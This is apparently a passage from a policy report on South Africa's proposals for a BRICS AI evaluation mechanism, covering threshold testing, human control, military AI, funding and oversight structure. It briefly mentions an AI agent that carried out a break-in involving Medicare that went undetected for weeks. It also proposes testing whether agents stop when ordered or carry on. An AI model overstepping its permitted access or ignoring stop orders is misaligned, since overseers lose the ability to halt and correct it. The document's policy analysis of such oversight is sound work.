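Capability-based rules depend on testing, and a small test may not show whether a model meets a legal threshold. When British and American testers examined Kimi K3 in July, it completed a long mock attack in one of ten attempts. Suppose the law required extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at least a quarter of the time. One success in ten is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%, so the regulator could not tell whether the law applied. Ten successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to roughly 6% to 17%, which is below the threshold. Better prompts might still raise the success rate, so the law would also have to specify how hard testers should try to raise it.

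The mechanism is most closely linked to the graded safeguards, because without an evaluator, BRICS governments would have to accept a company's own statement that its model was below the threshold. Open-weight models would have to be evaluated before release, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. China would have to require its companies to submit such models early, and some would probably object that the delay helped their American rivals.

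### Human control and military AI

A principle of human control requires at least that somebody can see what an AI system is doing, approve steps that are hard to undo, and stop it. Nobody could have stopped the Medicare agent during the break-in, because OpenAI only learned of it weeks later.

The BRICS leaders' 2025 statement on AI governance gives humans the final authority over AI. All eleven BRICS members also belong to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, whose members agreed in 2021 that life-and-death decisions should not, as a rule, be handed to AI systems. South Africa would therefore have little trouble getting members to accept the principle of human authority over AI, but more trouble getting them to agree on what a company must do to comply.

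An evaluator could turn the principle into a test. Its staff could give an agent 200 long tasks, order it to stop at a random point in each, and count how often it stops at once, finishes the step first or carries on. The UN panel has warned about loss of control but cannot run such a test. The network has already tested agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking, and its members could probably add this test fairly easily.

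BRICS members disagree about military AI. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Brazil and South Africa voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The resolution did not restrict any weapon, so members would find it even harder to agree on limits.

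Brazil and South Africa support a binding treaty. India has called one premature, and Russia argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient. China favours a ban, but it defines the banned weapons so narrowly that most military AI would be unaffected. For instance, the ban would cover only weapons that nobody can switch off after launch. If Ramaphosa wants human-control principles that all eleven members will sign, he will probably have to limit them to civilian uses, as the leaders did in 2025 and the UN did for its panel.

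### Money for national AI capacity

The UN's investment plans far exceed the money it can rely on. In 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. In February 2026 he set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Contributions would be voluntary, and he was still appealing for them. UN agencies also run training courses, but these are cheaper than computing power and do not replace it. The UN panel has no role in distributing money, and the network has no development fund.

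Some BRICS members have money to offer. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion programme for AI in Africa at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and China already provides training and open models. Recipients should ask who will own the equipment and who can switch it off, because a South African data centre whose chips are controlled by a foreign supplier would add computing power but little sovereignty.

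South Africa's proposals for an evaluator, incident reporting and graded safeguards were new in 2026. Ramaphosa proposed none of them at the BRICS summit in July 2025. In his remarks there, *Intervention by President Cyril Ramaphosa on Multilateralism, Economic-Financial Affairs and Artificial Intelligence*, he called the UN's AI principles a possible basis for "defining regulations and tools" and pointed to an AI task force that South Africa had set up as chair of the G20. He wanted AI to serve everyone and "not just a few billionaires".

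South Africa has struggled to settle its own AI policy. In April 2026 its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy soon after publishing it for comment, because some of the academic articles it cited did not exist. He thought someone had most likely included AI-generated references without checking them. The draft had proposed several new bodies, including a national AI safety institute.

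The withdrawal weakens Ramaphosa's negotiating position, because other governments can ask why South Africa does not begin at home. It also shows why he would want the investment, since a ministry that cannot reliably check a list of references will find it much harder to check a developer's safety report.

### Investment and oversight in one body

Developing countries need many of the same things to build AI as to test it, such as chips, engineers and good data in local languages. The same two servers could run a large open-weight model for testing and for a university. An engineer who learns to retrain a model on isiZulu medical questions can use the same skills to test whether retraining removes its safeguards. Investment would therefore help more BRICS members take part in evaluation as equals instead of supplying translators for a Chinese team.

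Skilled people are likely to be scarcer than machines. After Albanese announced his plans, Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" and how anyone would know that they could do the job. Those questions will be harder for Ethiopia to answer than for Australia, a rich country with an AI safety institute. Funding testers' salaries might improve oversight more than building another data centre, because engineers with rare skills can earn far more at AI companies.

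A body that pays for AI may be reluctant to criticise it. If BRICS financed a shared health assistant built on a Chinese model, and its own testers found that the assistant gave dangerous advice in Portuguese, reporting this would embarrass the people who had approved the project. The nuclear industry, another of Ramaphosa's comparisons, had this problem. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in the mid-1970s, after critics had complained for years that it put promotion ahead of safety.

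The International Atomic Energy Agency still both helps countries to use nuclear technology and inspects their nuclear material. Without the help, many developing countries would have had less reason to accept inspections. But separate departments do the two jobs, and inspectors do not have to defend the projects that their colleagues support.

BRICS could separate lending from evaluation further, because it already has a development bank. The New Development Bank could lend for data centres and training, while the mechanism received a fixed budget for testing and had no say in the loans. The mechanism would then be free to report that a project the bank had financed was unsafe. Members could still negotiate lending and evaluation together, so that a government that accepted incident reporting and safeguards also got help to build its own AI.
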